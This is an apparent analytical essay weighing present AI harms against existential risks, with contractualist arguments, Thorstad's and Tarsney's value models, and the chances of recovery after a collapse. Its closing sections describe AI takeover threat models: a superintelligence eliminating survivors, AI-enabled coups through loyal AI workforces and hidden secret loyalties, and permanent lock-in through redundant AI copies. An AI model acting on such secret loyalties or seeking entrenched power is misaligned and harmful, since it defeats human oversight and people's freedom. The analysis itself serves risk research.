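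One might answer that some people will die, whoever they turn out to be, and that their complaints are as strong as the patients'. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, accepts this when risks are independent. If a pill removes a 0.005% risk of fatal disease from each of 100 million people, and they fall ill independently, a doctor can expect it to save about 5,000 of them. But an AI catastrophe of the kind Arthur might prevent kills everybody or nobody. His research cannot save just 50 people, and the chance that it saves anyone is one in two million, so he cannot tell the ten patients that he expects anyone to live because he let them die.

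This reasoning counts against some policies that almost everyone supports. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city of 10 million people. Engineers can remove the danger, but only with money that would otherwise save one dying man. Removing the danger would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet comparing complaints one at a time favours saving the man. Curran agrees that this is hard for a contractualist to accept.

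Curran suggests that governments could justify whole programmes instead of single projects. If each project has a 1% chance of averting a separate disaster, 300 projects have about a 95% chance of averting at least one, so the government can expect to save somebody. If each project had Arthur's odds of one in two million, the programme would need about six million projects to reach the same chance. She admits that this solution can also justify a useless project as part of a programme that works.

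Defenders of work to prevent extinction can reply that extinction would kill everyone now alive, so their work aims to protect actual people as well as possible ones. This answers Curran only if action against AI risk would reduce each person's risk by enough, because she grants present and future people the same kind of claim. Arthur's 100 million people are already alive, and their claims are weak because he can do so little to reduce each person's risk.

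Suppose a treaty would cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5% (invented numbers). Harry could reasonably refuse to cross a road if crossing carried a 5% chance of death, so by Curran's test the claims of 8 billion people would be strong enough to be added together. Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions is a harder case because it would lower each American's risk by only about one in 1,800. Contractualists who never add claims would still save the patient, even if that meant giving up the treaty.

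The same rule can count against work on present harms. Suppose mosquito nets lower the risk of dying from malaria by one in 1,000 for each of a million children. The nets save about 1,000 lives, but if we compare only individual prospects, a single patient whom doctors can almost certainly save has a stronger claim than any of the children. Someone who has lost $2,000 to fraud has a weaker claim than each child. Curran also sets aside self-interest, so a public can spend its own money on its own survival without contradicting her.

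### Does talk of extinction distract?

The political argument is that warnings about extinction distract from present harms and so help the companies that cause them. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose values they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing their paper, summarises their charge that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. A belief's origins cannot settle whether it is true, but companies could exploit the belief even if it is.

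Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which avoided regulation by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead exaggerate future dangers, which makes present ones look small and the executives seem like the only people able to control the technology. He notes that policy papers from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she then pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

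His timeline suggests, but does not show, that the warnings caused the weaker rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For example, talk of extinction might have increased investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

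Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the warnings distract ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be.

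The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The adjusted P-value measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a result at least this large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
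| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 is the only result here that fits the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

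*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 blog post, takes this to show that the distraction claim is simply untrue. That goes too far, because the participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Reading a few headlines is also different from years of coverage and lobbying. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to follow budgets and draft laws over time.

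### Whether the two agendas share remedies

The dispute would matter less if the same measures dealt with both kinds of harm. DAIR's statement endorsed some of the open letter's proposals, including watermarks and other ways of tracing synthetic media. Disclosure of training data and legal liability for developers could also address both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats present harms as what Ord calls risk factors. On that view, reducing them would also lower existential risk.

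The two groups may also need the same voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to campaign on present harms, though the resulting laws might not address extinction.

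The best answer to this hopeful picture is that the agendas differ over who should be in charge. Someone worried mainly about extinction might want only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI, because a few are easier to supervise closely. DAIR counts the concentration of power among the harms to prevent, and wants migrants, gig workers and artists to have a say. Kayser-Bril's complaint about voluntary rules is similar, since those rules left companies to supervise themselves. The two groups can also disagree over money. Watermarks may serve both, but spending on inspectors to recover stolen wages, or on secure storage for dangerous models, does little for the other group's aims.

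### Where the seven cases fall

On evidence alone, A and B come first. C follows, because pandemics have happened before and people can test vaccines and warning systems. An asteroid strike, one version of G, is better documented than extinction by AI, though very unlikely. D, F and the AI version of G come last. E is harder to place, because its early stages may already be visible. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* cites more than a decade of evidence that automated decision systems concentrate power among those who deploy them, but that is far from evidence of a permanent dictatorship.

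Whether A or B comes first depends on which part of the argument from justice one stresses. A child dying of malaria has a stronger claim to help than most victims of fraud, which favours B. But malaria is mostly not caused by companies that profit from it, so anyone who gives special weight to wrongdoing may put A first. An AI regulator would work on A anyway, since malaria is outside its remit.

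Complaint-based reasoning prioritizes B over C, D or G only while those disasters remain unlikely or hard to prevent. If people knew that a pandemic or an asteroid was coming and could stop it, each potential victim would have as strong a claim as a child with malaria. Contractualists generally favor the larger group when claims are equally strong, so they would then rank G first, followed by D, C and B.

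## How much future value is at stake

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, which makes extinction look far worse than any other disaster, depends on humanity surviving for a billion years. Preventing extinction this century does not prevent it in the next. The philosopher David Thorstad therefore argues that people who think existential risk is very high should place much less value on reducing it than they usually do.

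### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a model he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing valuable happens afterwards. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of its future is

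v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20% per century, which is Thorstad's example of a pessimistic estimate. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The programme is therefore worth

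f × r × v/r = fv.

A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect a shorter future. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v.

A tenth of a century still amounts to a billion lives if 10 billion people live in each century. But a project that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth only a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

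Pessimism weakens the case even more if one measures cuts in percentage points. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.01 × v/0.2, or 0.05v, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, similarly concludes that a higher risk of extinction weakens people's incentive to invest in preventing it, because it makes them discount the future more.

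Later centuries might be worth more than this one because they could contain more people with better lives. The table shows how Thorstad values a 10% cut in this century's risk under different assumptions about growth.

| Value of the Nth century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
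| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

The last row might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions. Growth raises the expected value of the future, but by far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. Exponential growth is the exception, because it can fully offset even a high risk. If each century were worth 25% more than the one before, that would exactly offset a 20% risk per century, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially forever. Average income growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Growth of 25% a century is only about 0.2% a year, but it would also have to continue forever.

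### Three alleged mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a 2023 working paper that appeared in *Ethics* in 2024, Thorstad applied the same reasoning to published estimates.

One alleged mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the risk over all of time. Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by 10^-8 is worth 100 million lives. That is correct if the reduction gives humanity an extra 10^-8 chance of surviving all ten million centuries. But to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, some 100,000 times lower than 20%. If the risk is 20% per century and we lower it by 10^-8 in this century only, the gain is 10^-8 × 5v, where v is the value of one century. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, that is 50 lives.

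Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk from everything a project does not address. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for a million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost with a total risk of 20% per century, and then again assuming that the money reduces the biological risk only in this century.

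| Expected biological extinctions per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk and an effect in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

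(The inputs give $0.50, not $5, at the top of the first range.) Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Every estimate in the last column is higher than that. But the result depends heavily on the 20% total risk. If the total risk is 1%, the middle row returns to $18 to $50 when the money lowers the biological risk in every century, and rises to $1,800 to $5,000 when it lowers the risk only in this century.

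The remaining charge is that longtermists ask how many people a planet or galaxy could support instead of how many are likely to be born. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing killed humanity off, which is about 400,000 times fewer than Bostrom's 10^16.

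This forecast is fragile because it extends present habits over many centuries. Groups that have many children might come to make up most of the population, though Thorstad notes that their birth rates are falling too. He also accepts that digital minds might multiply in ways humans do not. But if his projection is even roughly right, far fewer future lives depend on avoiding extinction, and wars and famines matter more by comparison. Thorstad cites the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who estimate that such shocks affect the number of future lives perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

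### If the danger does pass

A pessimist can avoid most of these results by denying that risk stays constant. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that technological civilisations either learn to limit their own powers or destroy themselves.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that. The safe period is worth v(1 − s)/s to anyone who reaches it. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

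fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and this gain can never exceed v. The rest is the gain from a higher chance of reaching safety.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. If v is the value of one century, surviving is worth 10,000v, made up of v for this century and 9,999v for the safe period that follows. The cut is therefore worth 0.02 × 10,000v, or 200v, which is 2,000 times its value under constant risk.

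If the danger lasts ten centuries, humanity still has a 0.8^9, or 13.4%, chance of surviving the other nine. The gain from reaching safety falls to 0.02 × 0.134 × 9,999v, about 26.8v. The gain during the dangerous centuries adds 0.09v, for a total of about 27v. The same formula gives the other values.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
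|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares humanity under existential risk to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time they have left. Work on existential risk has astronomical value only if the danger is brief and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards.

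### Reasons to expect safety

Humanity has survived for about 10,000 generations, which would have been practically impossible if the risk had been 20% per century. So the risk must once have been much lower, but that does not mean it will fall again. Pessimists blame the present danger on powerful new technology, and Thorstad observes that future technology will be even more powerful.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. One example he considers is greater unity. A country with 5% of the world's population might care only about its own people, while a world government would care about twenty times as many. That could make preventing extinction up to twenty times as important to those in power, but in the example above the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000.

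Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. In his economic model, consumption raises existential risk and safety work lowers it. If consumption does not raise the risk much faster than safety work lowers it, the best policy eventually drives the risk towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

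Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main cause of the danger. Engineered viruses and misaligned AI come from advances in technology, and safety research can itself create dangerous technology. For example, a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer them towards it. His most serious objection is that Aschenbrenner assumes societies spend the best amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay, and the pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

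Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Settling around other stars might give better protection because of the distances between them, but only after many millennia.

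Many people who worry about AI would instead argue that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend, would itself end the danger. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that it could put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but doesn't address it, because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. This leaves his case against the time of perils incomplete, since many pessimists would rely on that argument.

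The argument from AI fits the numbers better than the other arguments. If most of today's risk comes from the first systems that can outthink people, humanity may have to face that risk only once, perhaps within decades. People would also have a strong reason to prevent an engineered pandemic in the meantime, since humanity can't reach safety if it dies out first.

However, a risk of 0.01% per century means that the arrangement fails, on average, once in a million years. No human institution has lasted nearly that long, and an AI that behaves well at first would have to keep doing so as it changed itself and built its successors. Several countries with aligned systems could still use them in wars against each other, and if only one group had such systems, the result might be case E, the permanent dictatorship. It seems reasonable to give the hypothesis a substantial probability, but not to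 treat it as an established fact that multiplies a programme's value by 2,000.

Thorstad is more sceptical. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he called the time of perils one of the most speculative ideas in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He also said he does not think existential risk is very high, so the 20% in his models is his opponents' figure. He suggested that once the claims about existential risk are corrected, preventing malaria might be worth more than preventing pandemics for the sake of the far future.

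### Later events that cancel present efforts

Even if humanity has a long future, the effects of what people do now may not last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney grants longtermists their usual moral assumptions and asks whether these effects fade faster than the value at stake grows over time.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, or roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to spend the money on reducing the risk that humanity dies out in the next 1,000 years. Tarsney assumes, very cautiously, that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for those 1,000 years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours that people will work in that time, so it raises the chance by

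0.01 × 20,000/10^16 = 2 × 10^-14.

The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an "exogenous nullifying event". This could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation that the money saved, or something good, such as the evolution of another intelligent species that would have replaced humanity anyway. In both cases, what happened in the first 1,000 years no longer makes a difference. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate q, the chance that the benefit survives for t years is e^(−qt), so q works like a discount rate.

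In one of his models, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. Spending the million dollars would then add 2 × 10^-14 × 6 billion, or 0.00012, healthy years for each year the benefit lasts. The benefit would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the supplements, so q must be below about 0.000000012.

In the other model, humanity starts settling space in 1,000 years and expands in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so a modest fall in q makes an enormous difference. Here the safety spending is worth more than the supplements if q is below about 0.000135, or 1.3% per century. The table gives its value as a multiple of theirs.

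| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

These rates apply only after the first 1,000 years, so a time of perils could begin and end before then. Thorstad objects that settlers would not leave a new planet as soon as they reached it. If they took 1,000 years to fill each planet before travelling five light-years to the next, humanity would expand about twenty times more slowly, and q would have to be roughly ten times lower for the safety spending to be the better option.

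Tarsney's caution about what money can achieve matters just as much. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a future Earth produced a hundred times as much value each year as it does now, safety spending would be the better choice even without space travel, as long as the annual risk q stayed below 0.006, or 45% per century. Nobody has measured how much a million dollars of safety spending achieves, so the comparison with malaria or vitamin A programs remains open even for people who agree about the far future.

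### The reply from small credences

The main reply to Thorstad and Tarsney is that nobody can be certain that the future is short or dangerous. If someone assigns even a small probability to a long and safe future, its huge value can account for most of the expected value of the future.

Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk does not help here, because a 10% cut is worth 0.1v at every level. The reply needs some credence in a future where risk falls or value grows. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20%, but gives a 1% credence to the hypothesis that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. For this person the cut is worth

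0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 2.1v,

which is 21 times its value under constant risk alone.

A much smaller credence has the same effect if the imagined future is safer. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, surviving this century would be worth a million v and the cut would be worth 20,000v, so a credence of one in 10,000 in that future also adds 2v. In Tarsney's model of space settlement, a one-in-a-million credence that cancelling events occur at a yearly rate of one in a million makes the safety spending worth at least 47 times as much as the supplements. He concludes that uncertainty makes the case for longtermism much more robust, but that the case then relies on small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

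In the example, the credence of one in 10,000 supplies about 95% of the cut's value, so someone who ignored probabilities that small would again value the cut at only 0.1v. The reply therefore works only for people who accept the result of multiplying tiny credences by vast values, a method many decision theorists dispute. They must also apply the method to bad futures, so an equally small credence in a vast future full of misery would count just as heavily against survival.

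People who find the time of perils fairly plausible do not need this form of the reply. At a credence of 30%, which is not a tiny probability, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 60v. But few individuals or charities can cut the risk that much. Tarsney's donor has a 2 in 100 trillion chance of making the difference, however confident the donor is about what comes afterwards.

### What happens to the gap between D and G

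Parfit thought the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing everyone was far greater than the difference between losing no one and losing 99%. Suppose the survivors of case D need three centuries to recover and lose 99% of each century's value, v (these numbers are invented). If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century after this one, extinction now (case G) would destroy 5v, while D would destroy 0.99 × (v + 0.8v + 0.64v), or about 2.4v. D would then be almost half as bad as G. If the risk instead fell to 0.01% per century after this one, G would destroy 10,000v and D about 3v, and the difference would be as large as Parfit believed.

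Case C also moves closer to G under constant risk. With 10 billion lives per century, the loss from extinction is 50 billion lives, which is 500 times the deaths in C, compared with a million times in the safe future. Case E would be much less permanent if the danger continued, because a dictatorship facing a 20% risk of extinction every century would last only about four more centuries on average. However, a regime strong enough to suppress dangerous technology might lower that risk and so prolong its own rule.

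## Which AI catastrophes would be permanent

However much value the future holds, a catastrophe takes it away only if humanity never recovers. Extinction (case G) rules out recovery. It is debatable how likely humanity would be to recover from the pandemic in case C, the death of 99% of people in case D, or the AI takeover in case F, and whether any real dictatorship could last as long as the one in case E.

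### Saving lives and protecting the future

*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) compares two rules for people who work on global catastrophes: minimise expected deaths, or protect humanity's long-term potential. The rules often lead to the same choices, but a remote store of seeds and technical manuals would prevent few expected deaths and might still determine whether survivors could rebuild.

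Many people who put long-term potential first think humanity would recover from anything short of extinction, so they work almost entirely on preventing extinction. Beckstead also puts long-term potential first, but he thinks disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people threaten it about as much as extinction does. Such disasters are far more likely, and recovery from them is not guaranteed.

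His argument rests on multiplying probabilities. The permanent part of a catastrophe's badness is

p × V,

where p is the chance that it leads to a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and V is the value of the future. If p is 1%, the permanent part is 0.01V, a hundredth of the loss from extinction. With 10^16 future lives at stake, that is 10^14 lives, a million times the deaths in case C. It would still be 500 million lives, five times the deaths in C, if a constant high risk of extinction made the future worth only 50 billion lives.

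To compare two dangers, we also have to multiply each loss by the chance that the event happens. With p at 1%, a disaster that leaves survivors threatens the future as much as extinction does if it is 100 times as likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic like C has a 10% chance of happening this century and a pandemic that kills everyone has a 0.1% chance. The expected permanent loss is then the same for both, since 0.1 × 0.01 × V for C equals 0.001 × V for extinction.

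Beckstead gives no figure for p, which he calls highly uncertain, but he guesses that recovery is much more likely than not. He thinks the two totals are roughly comparable for pandemics, nuclear war and most other dangers, but that AI may be an exception, because it may be about as likely to cause extinction as a smaller disaster.

The formula treats recovery as all or nothing, but Beckstead also worries that survivors might rebuild a worse civilisation. If C had a further 10% chance of leaving institutions that made the whole future 5% worse, that would add 0.1 × 0.05 × V, or 0.005V, to the expected loss, half as much again as the risk of permanent collapse.

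### What past disasters show

Case C would kill about 1.25% of the people now alive. The table compares it with the past disasters Beckstead lists, using his estimates.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75 to 200 million | 17% to 45% |
| First World War | 15 to 65 million | 1% to 4% |
| 1918 influenza | 50 to 100 million | 3% to 5% |
| Second World War | 40 to 85 million | 2% to 4% |
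| Case C | 100 million | 1.25% |
| Case D | 7.9 billion | 99% |

Humanity recovered from all four historical disasters. The Black Death killed 30% to 60% of Europe's people, and the population took about two centuries to recover, but cities, trade and learning survived and later grew. This is fairly good evidence that C's death toll alone would not end civilisation.

Beckstead is more cautious. He points out that the Black Death came before the rapid scientific and social progress of recent centuries, so it could not have interrupted that progress, and that the other disasters on his list each killed at most about 5% of the world's population. He adds that the Second World War could have ended worse, with lasting effects on social progress.

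Scholars disagree about why the rapid progress began. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass a lot of knowledge between generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought the progress required an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, without which nobody would have developed computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed a few centres of research could do lasting damage even if most people survived. Beckstead compares humanity to someone who wants a sapling to become a great redwood but has little experience with saplings, and so could not be confident that it would grow normally after losing 40% of its branches.

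He also considers how a disaster might help. It might frighten people into preparing for something worse, or delay dangerous technology until society was wiser. He doubts that either benefit would outweigh the harm. The 1918 influenza made people take later pandemics more seriously, but it did little to prepare them for nuclear weapons.

### Whether the survivors of D could rebuild

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez makes the most detailed attempt to estimate whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government for more than six months.

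| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Damaged infrastructure, severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

Case D leaves 80 million people alive, which puts it between the last two rows. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only once the population falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

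She expects the survivors to live at first on leftover food and supplies, which could last from about a year to a decade or more. This would give them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many would already know how to farm, because one to two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers. She takes seriously the cases of explorers who starved in places where local people thrived, such as the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, but notes that survivors would have tools and books. She found nearly all the information that could have saved these explorers, or a close substitute for it, in a popular survival guide.

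She is optimistic mainly because humanity needs only one group to survive. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the earth. To apply her method to D, suppose the 80 million survivors form 800 separate groups of 100,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 8,000 groups of 10,000 people, it is about 1 in 10^35.

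The result depends mostly on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. A drought kills the groups in one region, but a persistent engineered virus might reach them all. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. AI could be such a cause. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people in bunkers might survive a nuclear war or an asteroid, but that a superintelligent machine could look for survivors and remove them.

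Her estimates are also rough. She spent five to ten hours researching how people would find food and water in the mildest case, and one or two hours on whether they would kill each other. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for the subject.

Even if Rodriguez's estimates are right, survival would not guarantee recovery. She leaves aside centuries of stagnation, a second catastrophe and dystopias from which people never escape, all of which Beckstead considers. Survivors might use up the remaining fossil fuels before finding replacements, which would strengthen Bostrom's earlier worry that the most easily extracted coal and oil would already be gone. However, they would inherit a great deal of refined metal, and a small population would need less fuel.

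Another disaster could kill them while they were still weak. If the risk of a fatal second disaster is s per century and recovery takes n centuries, the chance that one happens first is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If survivors need 1,000 years to recover and face only natural risks, which Ord puts at about one in 10,000 per century, their chance of extinction in that time is about 0.1%. If weapons left over from before the collapse raised the risk to 1% per century (an invented figure), the chance would be 9.6%. Civilisation would have faced some risk during those centuries even without the collapse, so D includes only the added risk.

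Beckstead also fears that an authoritarian regime could take power in a weakened world and then use advanced technology to make its rule permanent, which would turn D into E. Less careful scientists in a more violent world might develop AI with the wrong goals. On this evidence, a 1% chance that D's survivors never recover looks too low. Several percent seems more reasonable, mostly because they might build such a regime or such an AI rather than because they might starve.

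### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Lock-in means entering a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. No dictatorship has achieved it, because dictators die and their heirs want different things, soldiers and officials change sides, crowds revolt, and foreign armies invade.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI with human-level abilities could remove most of these causes. A dictator cannot give an heir exactly the same goals, but engineers can copy an AI system exactly, including the goals it has learned, and the copy does not age. If the regime keeps backups in many places, no local disaster can destroy them all, and computers can repair a damaged copy by comparing it with the others.

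An example with invented numbers shows how strong this protection could be. Suppose a regime keeps eleven copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. Every year, computers reset all eleven to the version that most of them share. The regime can lose the original only if at least six copies fail in the same year. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of eleven, so the probability is about

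462 × (1/1,000)^6 ≈ 4.6 × 10^-16.

Over a million years, this adds up to roughly one chance in two billion. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it does not account for a flaw they all share or an attack on all of them at once.

A regime that had stored its founders' goals exactly would still have to work out how to apply them to events the founders never imagined. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that it could restart earlier versions of its AI systems, unaffected by anything that had happened since, and use their judgement to settle disputes or detect drift.

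A regime also has to enforce its decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. Automated police and soldiers would remove this check, and AI surveillance might let a state stop a revolt before it began.

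Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that technology would allow such an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their conclusion assumes that engineers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, and that no rival is strong enough to interfere. Better alignment would make F less likely but could make E easier to achieve, because a dictator who cannot trust AI systems still needs human helpers.

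Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how someone might gain such power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber-attacks. The people most likely to try are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could succeed even in an established democracy.

Forethought names three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier. Institutional leaders could create an AI workforce loyal to them alone, so a president who wanted to ignore an election would no longer need officers willing to help. An AI system could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so an army might install software that would later obey somebody else. A few people might also have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, leaving those who would normally resist with nothing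 comparable.

Case E requires more than a successful coup. The new rulers would control only one country, and they would still have to dominate the others or join them in a stable arrangement. They would also have to build the systems needed for lock-in before they died or quarrelled. Preventing coups is useful on nearly every view of the future, since even a dictatorship that lasts 30 years can do immense harm, and only the longtermist argument for preventing them depends on these later steps.

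### Why it might fall anyway

Sceptics think the effects of even very powerful regimes fade over time. Their best evidence is that every empire has fallen or changed almost beyond recognition, including many whose rulers expected them to last forever.

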